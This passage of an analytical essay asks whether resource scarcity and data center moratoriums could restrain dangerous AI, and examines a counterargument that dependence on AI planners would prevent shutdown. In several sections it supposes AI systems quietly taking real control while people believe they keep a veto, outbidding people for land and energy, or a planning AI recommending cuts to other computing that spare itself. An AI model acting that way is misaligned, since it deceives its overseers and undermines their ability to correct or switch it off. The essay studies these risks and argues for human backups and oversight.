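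The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had suggested that even a tiny share of an enormously rich economy would make everyone wealthy. Pueyo replies that food and other necessities depend on land and energy, which growing firms would also want. If poor people's incomes rose tenfold while this competition made food fifty times as expensive, they could buy only a fifth as much food as before. He points to biofuels, which compete with food crops for farmland.

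Pueyo saw some hope in AI's threat to the rich. They can protect themselves from most environmental damage, but AI would replace senior managers and investors too. Owners who kept collecting profits would be like parasites on a host smarter than they are, without the fast breeding that mainly keeps parasites alive in nature. The rich would lose their privileges under degrowth, but he thought they would live much better than if they lost them to machines. He expected a few to realize this early and persuade others.

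This is probably the weakest step in his argument. An investor can make a fortune from AI long before machines make investors redundant, and one who holds back alone gives up that fortune. Even the AI company leaders who fear the technology could kill everyone have kept building it. Owners also have legal rights over their firms, and a government devoted to markets would presumably enforce those rights, so firms could not easily stop paying their owners.

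Pueyo doubted that governments could simply ban dangerous features in software. He wanted to change what makes a firm grow, so that customers and public agencies would favor firms that pay well and use few resources. One tool is the "common good balance sheet," an audited score of a firm's social and environmental record. He would add a measure of how dangerous the firm's software is. He also expected weaker competition to slow technological change, including in the most advanced AI, because firms would have much less reason to race. But most large economies would have to change together, before what he called a point of no return.

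### Enough instead of the maximum

O'Neill and colleagues develop Pueyo's idea into a set of policies. They argue that AI will not serve people well if the economy around it rewards endless growth, and call this the economic alignment problem.

Their most concrete proposal is to cap resource use. A government could limit the electricity data centers use, or give developers a "compute budget," a fixed allowance of computing. It could also tax resource use heavily enough that resource-intensive AI applications would be worth running only if they brought large benefits. Both measures are meant to contain the rebound effect.

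They also want AI to aim for enough instead of the maximum, which economists call satisficing. An optimizer looks for the option with the highest score on one measure, such as profit or GDP. A satisficer accepts any option x that passes two sets of tests:

- need_j(x) ≥ minimum_j, for every human need j
- pressure_k(x) ≤ maximum_k, for every environmental pressure k

One proposal would test an AI on human needs, including health, education and employment, and on environmental pressures, including carbon emissions and water use. Both lists come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut," a diagram of a space in which everyone has enough and nature can cope. A high score on one test could not make up for failing another, so an AI that caused mass unemployment would fail even if it provided excellent health care.

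O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine such a system behaving like Bostrom's paper clip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Bostrom, however, warned that a modest target does not make a powerful AI safe. A machine told to make exactly a million paper clips might use ever more resources to check that it had counted correctly. An AI told to keep emissions below a limit might also take drastic steps to become slightly more certain that it had met the limit.

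The third proposal is to favor "tool AI," specialized systems that people use on particular problems, over agents that make decisions on people's behalf. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This proposal comes closest to addressing dangerous power, since a system that takes no actions cannot seize control, but a person could still use a tool to design a biological weapon. The rule would also need a separate justification, because a shortage of electricity is no reason to prefer a tool to an agent that uses the same amount.

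### Getting every country to join

A cap in one country doesn't stop others from building, and rivalry makes each state reluctant to go first. O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons. They also see a strong argument for nationalizing AI development or moving it to an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics center. A single laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI would satisfy the fourth premise. They say little about how to persuade the United States and China to hand over their most valuable technology.

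*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) also describes how the pursuit of "AI sovereignty" makes more countries compete for chips and power. Many countries reasonably want control over their own AI so that a handful of foreign companies do not decide everything. Efficiency can increase this competition. When DeepSeek showed that a strong model could take far less computing than its rivals, it may have convinced more governments and companies that they could afford one too.

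Poor countries can also object that a uniform cap is unfair. They have used little of the world's computing so far, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that many lack the clean power that green rules would require. They would probably ask for larger allowances, as they did when CFCs were restricted.

### Which AI a cap would stop first

Even a cap that every country accepted might leave frontier AI alone. That depends on what exactly it limits:

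| Limit | What would probably go first |
|---|---|
| Total electricity, with tradable allowances | The least profitable computing |
| Carbon emissions | Computing that runs on coal and gas |
| Computing per company | The largest developers' projects |
| Permits for large new sites | New campuses in that area |
| Model size | The largest models |

Suppose a country's data centers use 100 TWh a year, and the government caps them at 50 TWh and lets companies trade allowances. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on recent chips takes about 0.06 TWh, so a developer would need roughly 0.1 percent of the allowances for it, or a little over 1 percent if it also used ten times as much energy on experiments. The developer could easily outbid a company that generates entertainment videos, so a cap like this would restrict frontier training last.

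Wiesner and colleagues, who favor caps, would restrict the most resource-intensive AI in holiday planning, personalized advertising and entertainment, but keep it for work such as cancer research and climate modeling. Those priorities make sense for a society short of power, but they could leave dangerous AI in use. An AI that can do original cancer research is likely to be among the most capable, and some of the same skills could help someone make a pathogen.

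A limit on carbon emissions is even easier to meet without giving up capability. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, who want the industry to commit to one, estimate that the chips alone used 21.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Meta's Llama 3.1. The run would emit 8,930 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in the United States, 14,737 in India and only 750 in Sweden, where electricity is much cleaner. A company could do nearly twelve such runs in Sweden for the emissions of one in the United States.

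Wiesner and colleagues suggest two limits that would affect frontier developers sooner. The first is compute budgets for institutions, which would constrain the largest developers first. The second would let AI systems train and improve themselves only within a fixed energy or carbon budget. This could slow AI's help in building its successors, though better algorithms would let developers do more each year with the same budget.

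Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, goes further and would avoid very large models altogether. He thinks tiny models or ordinary statistics could handle virtually all real uses of AI. Of these environmental proposals, his most directly targets frontier models, but a fixed limit on size would quickly become less effective. O'Neill and colleagues calculate that the smallest model able to score above 60 percent on a broad knowledge test halved in size every 3.3 months between 2022 and 2024. At that pace, a model could match one about 12 times larger from a year earlier. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, although the true rate could be quite different because the estimate rests on five models and one test.

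### New York's moratorium

No government has adopted a general cap on AI computing for environmental reasons, but some have temporarily stopped approving new data centers. New York went furthest among American states. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing certain state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. She expected the pause to last up to a year while officials studied the industry's effects. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the order sets no deadline and lasts until the review is finished.

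The order lets a project go ahead if the state had declared its application complete before July 14 or if it needs only local permits. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) says this exemption covers Empire AI, the state's own computing consortium. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* also lists quantum computing and biomedical research as exempt.

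The threshold is high compared with what training needs. A 49-megawatt data center could run about 24,500 of the Blackwell chips described earlier, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 47 days. A developer could therefore train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in a data center too small for the order to cover.

In May, New York Governor Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium" on data centers because she did not want to seem inhospitable to a growing industry, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. Two months later she ordered one, saying that the scale of 30 pending applications had helped change her mind. She then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. Her Republican opponent accused her of failing to prepare for the industry, but she won in November.

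The pause is still in force, and the dispute has moved to the review. The state's Public Service Commission proposed the review's scope on September 17. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026), a local news report, says the scope covers customers' bills, water, air quality, noise and public health. But Earthjustice's statement *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) says that it and 23 other groups complained in November that the draft was mainly about connecting data centers to the grid. In a later statement, *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), Earthjustice objected that speakers at the state's only technical conference assumed fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040. If so, officials are already planning for data centers to arrive.

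The legislature had passed its own bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold, separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and requirements for renewable power. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that the bill had not yet reached the governor on December 2, when lawmakers held a rally for it. By the same calculation as before, a 19-megawatt site, just under the bill's threshold, would take about four months to do the run.

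### Maine, the local pauses and the November ballots

Maine nearly became the first state to adopt a statewide moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She said she supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* (2026).

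By June, legislators had also proposed moratoriums in more than a dozen other states, though most remained proposals. Georgia's bill, for example, would have prevented local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, but it had not advanced since it was introduced. Local governments have moved faster, and in July a Maryland county adopted a two-year pause, Inside Climate News reported.

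On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction in different ways, and a month later it is too soon to know how many projects they will stop. The results show widespread opposition among voters in the places that held these votes, but those places may already have been the most worried.

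### What became of the earlier limits in Amsterdam and Ireland

European pauses have had longer to show results. In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers because they were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. The pause ended after about a year. Amsterdam then confined new data centers to certain districts, set efficiency standards and allowed roughly 670 megawatts of further growth by 2030. It later tightened these rules.

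Dutch restrictions on data centers spread from the local to the national level. In 2022, after protests against a huge data center that Meta planned in the town of Zeewolde, the national government barred municipalities for nine months from approving the largest sites. It then made the restriction permanent, except in two areas in the north. Meta dropped the Zeewolde project. This is probably the best example of local opposition growing into a national limit, though the limit concerns where companies may build, not how much computing the country may use.

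Ireland's limit came closer to a response to scarcity. By 2021 data centers used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity, and officials feared blackouts. The energy regulator told grid operators to be much more selective about new data center connections, and around Dublin the operators effectively stopped offering them. But data centers that already had contracts could keep growing, and data centers' share of electricity use reached 22 percent in 2024. Some developers planned their own gas generators instead of waiting for the grid. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections again, with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and most of their electricity must eventually come from new Irish renewable projects.

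Both countries later replaced their initial halts with conditions, and New York seems to be heading the same way. Hochul ordered officials to consider making data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades and contribute to an insurance pool, and to help towns negotiate benefits such as local hiring. A frontier developer can afford all of this more easily than its smaller competitors.

### How much computing the limits have stopped

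Nobody has a reliable total for how much development these limits have halted. In New York, data center developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts as of May 2026, but that is an upper bound on what the state's moratorium halts, because developers often file requests for sites they never build on and the order exempts some serious projects. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted investment at $10 billion. That is a little over 1 percent of the $800 billion a year that AI companies spend on data centers, by the estimate Horton cites.

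Local opposition had blocked $18 billion and delayed $46 billion of American data center projects by March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition. Over the next three months, another $98 billion of projects were blocked or delayed. Some projects went ahead in another form. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a large data center, the developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses less water. The project is counted as a victory for opponents, although the data center may still be built.

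Growth in the industry also makes a loss of capacity less important than it sounds. Horton's projection has American AI data centers growing tenfold in five years, to 50 gigawatts in 2030. If the country permanently lost a fraction f of its capacity but kept growing at the same pace, it would reach any given level later by

60 × log₁₀(1/(1 − f)) months

| Capacity lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months |
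| 24% | 7 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 90% | 5 years |

The 24 percent row shows the effect if all 12 gigawatts in New York were real, meant for AI, due by 2030 and never built anywhere else. Each of these assumptions is generous, so the order would probably set American computing back by weeks at most. The effect on capability would be even smaller, because developers would cut less valuable uses before frontier training and would keep improving their methods.

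So far, these measures have restricted individual data center sites. They have slightly slowed the growth of total computing, and there is no sign that they have delayed a frontier model. They could matter more for the largest campuses, which need a gigawatt or more in one place, because few sites can supply that much power and a developer that loses one may wait years for another.

### Electricity bills and the fear of AI

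The stated reasons for the moratoriums have little to do with dangerous AI. According to Foley & Lardner, New York's order is based on the principle that ordinary customers should not pay for grid upgrades that serve large users, and nearly every dispute of this kind is about who pays. The order's review must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Opponents in the November votes also mostly cited utility bills, water and air pollution.

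*Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) quotes the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who assumes that society needs some data centers and asks where they should go and how to reduce the harm to their neighbors. On this view, a quiet data center that pays for its own clean power and uses little water is a success, even if it is used to train a dangerous AI model.

Unlike environmental limits, Bloomington's 2026 resolution on artificial general intelligence concerns a kind of AI, regardless of how it is powered or where it runs, so a developer could not satisfy it with better cooling or a payment to the town. But a city resolution usually states a position without binding anyone, and a city has no authority over laboratories elsewhere. The local measures that can block construction are mostly about utility bills and water.

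New York addresses the dangers of AI itself in a separate law, which takes effect in January 2027. The law requires large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not limit computing. The moratorium does restrict construction, but state officials will decide when to end it without considering whether AI has become safer.

Opponents of data centers may have broader motives than the reasons they give officially. Someone who fears AI, or fears losing a job to it, might testify about noise at a planning hearing because the planning board can act on noise. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a national moratorium on data centers partly on the grounds that democracy needs time to catch up with AI. Solving the water problem will not satisfy opponents who think like him, though a developer can win over those who mostly care about their bills by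 offering cheaper electricity.

### Whether the limits will spread or the building will move

One reason to expect national limits is how fast the politics changed. Within a few months, Hochul went from ruling out a moratorium to campaigning on one, and other politicians will have noticed that she won. Legislators across the United States have filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). When one place bars data centers, its neighbors also get more applications, which gives them a reason to bar data centers too. The Dutch government acted for roughly this reason, since it did not want individual towns to decide where giant data centers went.

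A real shortage could strengthen this pressure. Household bills would rise while data centers kept buying power, and a government might find it much easier to restrict the data centers than to ration power to homes. This is the most plausible way environmental politics could lead to a serious limit on AI in one country.

But such limits also face strong opposition. The Highland County Press article *New York governor urged pull plug AI data centers* reports that the Trump administration has vowed to override state AI rules that it believes would cripple the industry. A federal moratorium therefore looks unlikely soon. Towns want to avoid noise, but they also compete for tax revenue, and the Jay mill shows how one hoped-for project can outweigh a general policy. Developers have also kept planning large American projects despite the campaigns against them.

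Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. In the meantime, developers turned to Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, where capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to hundreds of megawatts in 2024. Johor's cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, but Singapore's pause clearly helped move construction across the border.

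Frontier training is particularly easy to move because it can take place wherever there is power, while a bank or a video service may want its computers near its customers so that they respond quickly. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, when American rules on data centers were looser than they are now. If the United States restricted construction at home, it could stop training from moving abroad by also banning exports of its companies' best chips. It already limits which chips China can buy, but it does so to protect national security rather than to save electricity or water.

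## The counterargument that AI would already be planning for scarcity

The main counterargument to the hope that depletion will restrain AI is that AI would already be deciding who gets scarce power and water. Limits on data centers address only AI's own use of those resources.

Nobody seems to have set the objection out in full, although several writers have supplied parts of it. It needs four premises:

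1. Depletion is a slow, foreseeable and complicated planning problem.
2. Societies give such problems to the best planner they have.
3. An AI that could become dangerous will be that planner before shortages are acute.
4. Once supplies depend on the AI, removing it makes the shortages worse.

Together they describe people handing planning over to AI and then becoming so dependent on it that they hesitate to switch it off because of the harm that would cause.

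### Where the fear of dependence comes from

People worried about depending on machines long before they had computers. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveler visits a country that has destroyed its modern machines and reads the treatise that persuaded it to. The treatise describes what would happen if people suddenly lost every tool they have, even knives and clothes, along with the knowledge of how to make more. They would be "extinct in six weeks." People came to depend on machines this much because those who use them wherever it is profitable do best, so there is a sensible reason to adopt each new one. The treatise still calls for destroying every machine people can spare. The Erewhonians scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, and a civil war over the question reportedly halves the population. In the novel, dependence makes restraint very destructive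 but not impossible.

In E.M. Forster's gloomier story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, where a worldwide Machine feeds them and lets them talk to one another. They gradually lose the ability to live without it. Fashionable thinkers see no point in visiting the surface, so the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to breathe there. Each engineer masters one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When the music and the bathwater go bad, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repair system needs repair. The Machine has no plan to harm anyone. People die when it fails because they have thrown away their backup and forgotten how it works, which could also happen with an AI that always did as it was told.

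The best-known version of the idea comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, found a passage by Kaczynski in a book by Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

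Kaczynski thought that people would come to depend on machines without deliberately handing over power or losing it in a machine revolt. As society's problems became more complicated and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually nobody would be able to make the decisions that kept the system running, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." This passage is the closest anyone came to the four premises, although it does not mention depletion. Kaczynski also considered an outcome in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else depends on that elite.

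Joy described his worries to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired. Hillis replied that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to the changes, and he did not seem troubled. But in Kaczynski's account, people lose control through this kind of gradual adjustment.

Pueyo, who proposed the thought experiment about automated firms, also wrote that a point of no return "could occur well before superintelligence emerges." Computers were spreading into every part of life and making people dependent on them, while firms were getting better at shaping what people want. People can come to depend on an AI too much to remove it even if it is not smarter than they are. If he is right, a shortage would lead people to restrain AI only if it came before they were dependent, which would be earlier than the arrival of dangerous AI.

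Pueyo also thought that automated firms might coordinate to deal with shared problems such as resource limits, but he saw no reason for them to set any resources aside for people. So an AI could, in a sense, solve depletion and still leave people short of food.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, consumers do about 70 percent of the spending, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, companies and governments can ignore people more safely, even if no AI seeks power.

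Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to hand decisions over to AI. They expect AI to become better and faster at deciding on investments, supply chains and the allocation of resources. A company that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to competitors that did not, and a government would fear falling behind its rivals in defense and economic planning. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer and fewer of them could replace it. Attempts to fix one problem could worsen another. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, its citizens would rely on a government that no longer needed them, much as in some oil-rich states.

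In this account, AI can itself cause scarcity for people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials even while the economy grows. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier made a similar prediction, which Joy also quotes, that competition among robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford. He thought governments could still tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

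*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Believers in depletion reject that assumption, so *Gradual Disempowerment* cannot count as evidence that AI would keep advancing through a shortage. But the pressures it describes could operate without much further progress, because a company has reason to replace staff with any existing AI that does their job better or more cheaply.

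### What AI plans in 2026

On September 17, 2026, the day it proposed the scope of its data center review, New York's Public Service Commission also required the utilities it regulates to report on their use of AI twice a year. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the requirement as one of the first in the country. The uses include inspections, outage modeling and customer service, according to King (2026) in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Robert Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the regulators see new risks for critical infrastructure. The phrase "growing dependency" would fit in Kaczynski's passage, but AI still has a supporting role in these jobs. A utility that lost its outage model would probably restore power more slowly, but customers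 outside the outage would still have electricity.

Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to service first, as Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. Uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, have held back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not work out afterward what an AI system had read or done, and why. This makes utilities cautious for now, but if they stopped being cautious, their review of the AI's decisions would be close to worthless for the same reason.

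More ambitious tools are being developed. *Machine Learning Curves* (Rod Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with MIT on machine learning to plan new grid connections. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI that would speed up connection studies and support grid operators in real time. At least at first, it would support operators by giving them advice.

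Older and simpler software already goes further. About every five minutes, American grid operators run programs that find the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading the lines and send each power plant its output level. People write the rules and can step in, but they do not check every instruction. The table lists this and some other examples with measured results.

| Field | System | What it does by itself | Reported result |
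|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Dispatch and market software, US Midwest, 2007–10 | Sets plant output, with operators watching | $2–3 billion saved |
| Cooling | Google's data centers, 2018 | Runs the cooling within set limits | About 30% less energy for cooling |
| Mining | Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mill, Arizona, 2018 | Recommends settings, which staff accept or reject | About 5% more ore processed |
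| Mining | Rio Tinto's driverless trucks, Australia, 2016 | Drives, while people plan the mine | About 15% lower hauling costs |
| Farming | Dutch greenhouse contest, 2018 | Sets climate and watering, with a team on call | Best of five AI teams earned more than expert growers |
| Farming | John Deere's camera-guided sprayer, 2024 | Decides which weeds to spray | 59% less herbicide |
| Water | Sewer controls in South Bend, Indiana | Opens and closes valves | Over 70% less sewage overflow |

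Most of these figures come from companies that own or sell the systems, and some of the software is closer to ordinary automation than to a frontier model. Each system also has one owner and a fairly clear aim, unlike the task of dividing a country's diesel between farmers and hospitals. Academic research has a similar bias. O'Neill and colleagues note that over 80 percent of studies portray AI's environmental effects as positive, but that most examine AI applied to a particular problem and neglect its wider effects on the economy.

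Google's cooling system shows how an AI that gives advice can end up making the decisions. In 2016 the company's engineers had an AI recommend settings, which the operators reviewed and applied. The operators learned some useful tricks from it but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 Google was letting the AI run the cooling directly, with safety limits and a way for operators to take over. This was reasonable, since the AI saved energy and direct control spared the operators that effort.

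Governments have been less willing to hand over real decisions. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot named Diella the title of minister and said it would take charge of public contracts. The decree made Rama responsible for how it worked, so a person was still legally in charge. But supervision can lag behind use. A state audit found that New York City had only partly adopted 2023 recommendations on governing its AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

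Finance has probably gone furthest in handing decisions to automated systems. Pueyo cites an estimate that they made between half and two thirds of American share trades about a decade ago. But a person or a company still owns the shares and sets the goal. No government is known to have let an AI decide alone how to divide its country's energy, food or water among competing users.

### Whether depletion is a planning problem

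Groundwater depletion is a good example of a slow, foreseeable problem. Scientists measure wells across the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies farms from South Dakota to Texas, and can estimate roughly when a county will run short. Getting farmers to pump less is harder, because a farmer who cuts back alone may only be leaving the water for a neighbor to pump. In 2013, farmers in part of Sheridan County, Kansas, began a five-year plan to pump about 20 percent less. They needed an agreement and a way to enforce it, and more expertise in hydrology would not have provided either.

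Other shortages arrive too suddenly for a long handover to AI. When the Strait of Hormuz closed in 2026, governments had days to respond. A sudden crisis might make them more eager to use whatever AI they had, but they would have little time to grow dependent on it.

Depletion still poses hard technical problems, such as running a grid on wind and sunlight or growing the same crop with less fertilizer, and AI could be very useful for these. Much of a shortage, though, is a dispute about who goes without. An AI can work out the consequences of each option, but somebody still has to decide whose needs count most.

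### Good advice often goes unused

Canadian government scientists recommended limiting the 1989 northern cod catch off Newfoundland to 125,000 tons. The fisheries minister set the limit at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have put thousands of people out of work. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Canada had good planners but did not do what they recommended. Similarly, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 percent since climate scientists released their first big international report in 1990.

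An AI might give better advice than those scientists did, but the main problem was that fishing towns did not want to lose their income. They would have had to give up just as much with a more accurate forecast.

The Soviet Union fits even less well with the idea that societies give planning to the best planner. It had constant shortages and an official belief in planning. In 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov asked its leaders to pay for a national computer network to help run the economy. The finance minister and the statistics agency opposed the network, partly because it threatened their power, and the leaders approved only a much weaker version. Maas counts the network among the technologies that governments abandoned.

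Chile's experience supports the counterargument. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government hired Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to build Cybersyn, a system for tracking the factories it had nationalized. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used Cybersyn's network of telex machines to find out where goods were short and to direct about 200 trucks that were still running. The shortage made the government take the system much more seriously. But officials still made the decisions, and the military coup of 1973 ended the project.

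Politicians also give up authority when a decision is too unpopular for them to want to make. The US Congress struggled for years to close unneeded military bases because every base had a local politician to defend it. In 1988 it let a commission draw up a list that Congress could only accept or reject as a whole. A government that had to decide which towns would lose electricity might let an AI decide for the same reason. This seems more likely than politicians handing over authority because they admire the AI's intelligence. It would be a bad way to hand over authority, because they would be trying to avoid responsibility for the result.

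Societies sometimes give hard problems to the best planner available, most readily when the need is urgent and no powerful ministry or industry stands to lose. With resource depletion, the need often becomes urgent only late, and some powerful ministry or industry almost always stands to lose.

### Whether the planner would be the dangerous AI

The counterargument has a serious gap, because dependence on one kind of AI does not prevent people from restraining another. A country could depend completely on a program that balances its grid and have nothing to fear from it, since the program cannot write malware, design a pathogen or persuade anyone of anything. People could shut down the most advanced general models and leave the grid software running.

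Planners could come to rely on more general AI as their job broadens. Balancing a grid takes mathematics, but planning for a national shortage also means reading laws, anticipating what companies will do and explaining to a region why it is getting less. A general model would be better at that than a grid optimizer. It might also be cheaper, since a water company could use the same model as a power company instead of paying for a custom tool.

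Upgrades could have the same effect less noticeably. Suppose a ministry signs a contract for planning software in 2028, and the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. Officials come to depend on the service while it is harmless, and by 2032 it is a far more capable system that nobody separately decided to adopt. They could insist on keeping the 2028 version, but would then have to give up better forecasts during a shortage.

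A good planner might also recommend cutting back on computing. In Ireland, data centers use more than a fifth of metered electricity, so any sensible planner preparing for a severe winter shortage would consider cutting their use early. A 2025 Texas law requires many new large power users, including data centers, to be able to reduce their use in a grid emergency. An AI that helped ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, plan for emergencies would therefore have to count data centers among the loads that can be switched off.

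Planning for scarcity would not necessarily restrain the AI doing the planning. If it ran on a thousand Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, it would need only 2 megawatts. It could recommend closing nearly every other data center in the country and keep running. Its supplier might also sell computing to other customers, which would give the supplier a financial reason not to want such advice. A government would be wise to get a second opinion from someone who earns no money from data centers.

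### What happens when people switch the planner off

Two grid failures show how much a backup matters. In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators did not notice for more than an hour. They missed the loss of several power lines, which helped cause a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and disabled some of the utilities' controls. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked manually and the crews knew how to use them.

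Scarcity makes switching off the AI more harmful even if the AI contributes no more than before. Suppose a region needs 100 units of energy. If people take over from the AI without practice, they get 8 percent less out of the same equipment, compared with only 2 percent less if they have a well-practiced backup.

| Supply with the AI running | Extra shortage after switching off, no backup | Extra shortage with a practiced backup |
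|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 105 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 2 |
| 95 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

With 115 units, the region can switch the AI off and still meet everyone's needs, but with 100 units, switching it off leaves the region 8 units short. The region has lost its reserve between those two rows, while the AI's ability and authority have stayed the same. This is the best support for the claim that scarcity would deepen reliance on AI, even if the AI is not superintelligent.

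But an 8 percent shortage would not amount to suicide. In 2001, after a drought drained the reservoirs behind its hydroelectric dams, Brazil told most electricity customers to use about 20 percent less. They largely managed it for around nine months, without the rolling blackouts people had feared, though the economy suffered. Switching off the AI would be as bad as Kaczynski thought only if the AI contributed much more than any system in use today, or if the region were much closer to famine.

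How much people should be willing to suffer also depends on what they fear from the AI. If switching it off does harm C, leaving it on risks a disaster of size D, and the chance of that disaster is p, they should switch it off when

p × D > C

With C at 8 and D at 1,000, they should act once p is above 0.8 percent. A practiced backup lowers C to 2 and the threshold to 0.2 percent. For a disaster that might kill everyone, even a large C should not stop them. So dependence does not make it rational to leave a dangerous AI running, but it does mean officials have to weigh a certain and immediate harm against one that they may not believe in and that voters have not seen.

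Backups reduce this problem but are hard to maintain. They cost money every year and look wasteful as long as the AI works. The skills also fade, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in human skills well before AI has fully replaced human workers. The respirators in Forster's story disappear because hardly anyone uses them. A shortage would increase the temptation to cut the backup team, since the money spent on the team could buy fuel.

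### Four ways it could go

The outcome depends on whether scarcity comes before AI is good enough that a government would want it to plan the country's supplies, and on whether people hand that planning over to it. Such an AI may or may not be dangerous yet.

| | AI takes over planning | People keep control of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI comes first | The counterargument holds if the AI is general and people have no good backup | It fails, though AI may become dangerous anyway |
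| Scarcity comes first | It can hold later, if people depend on a weak planner that keeps improving | It fails, and the hope for restraint has its best chance |

If capable AI takes over planning before scarcity becomes acute, the country already depends on it when the shortage starts, so the government cuts other computing and protects the AI that does the planning. This counterargument matters only if the AI is good enough to plan for scarcity but not yet dangerous. A shortage could then still restrain it in time, but the country's dependence would prevent that. If the AI is already dangerous, the shortage comes too late whether or not the country depends on it.

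Suppose instead that capable AI comes first but people keep control of planning. They use it for advice, review its recommendations and keep the old procedures working. When shortages come, they can treat AI as one more user of electricity. Dependence on AI would not stop them from restraining it, although the wealth of AI companies and rivalry between countries still might.

The world of late 2026 looks most like this. AI is capable enough to be useful, people make nearly all the large decisions about supplies, and New York's regulators are at least asking utilities what they use. KMO, the podcaster who once expected peak oil to prevent the singularity, does not expect this arrangement to last. In *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* he predicts that AI systems may let people believe they are in charge long after their "veto power becomes symbolic." He gives little evidence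 for this forecast, but Google's tired operators are a small example of how it could start.

If scarcity comes first, governments might still hand planning to whatever AI they have. Hagens's suggestion that indebted governments see AI as their last way to keep growing gives some support to this. An early planner might be too weak to be dangerous, and the shortage might slow its improvement. The counterargument would then hold only if developers could keep upgrading the planner and people still could not do without it by the time it became dangerous. Chile's experience with Cybersyn makes it believable that governments would hand over planning, but it isn't evidence that either of these conditions would be met.

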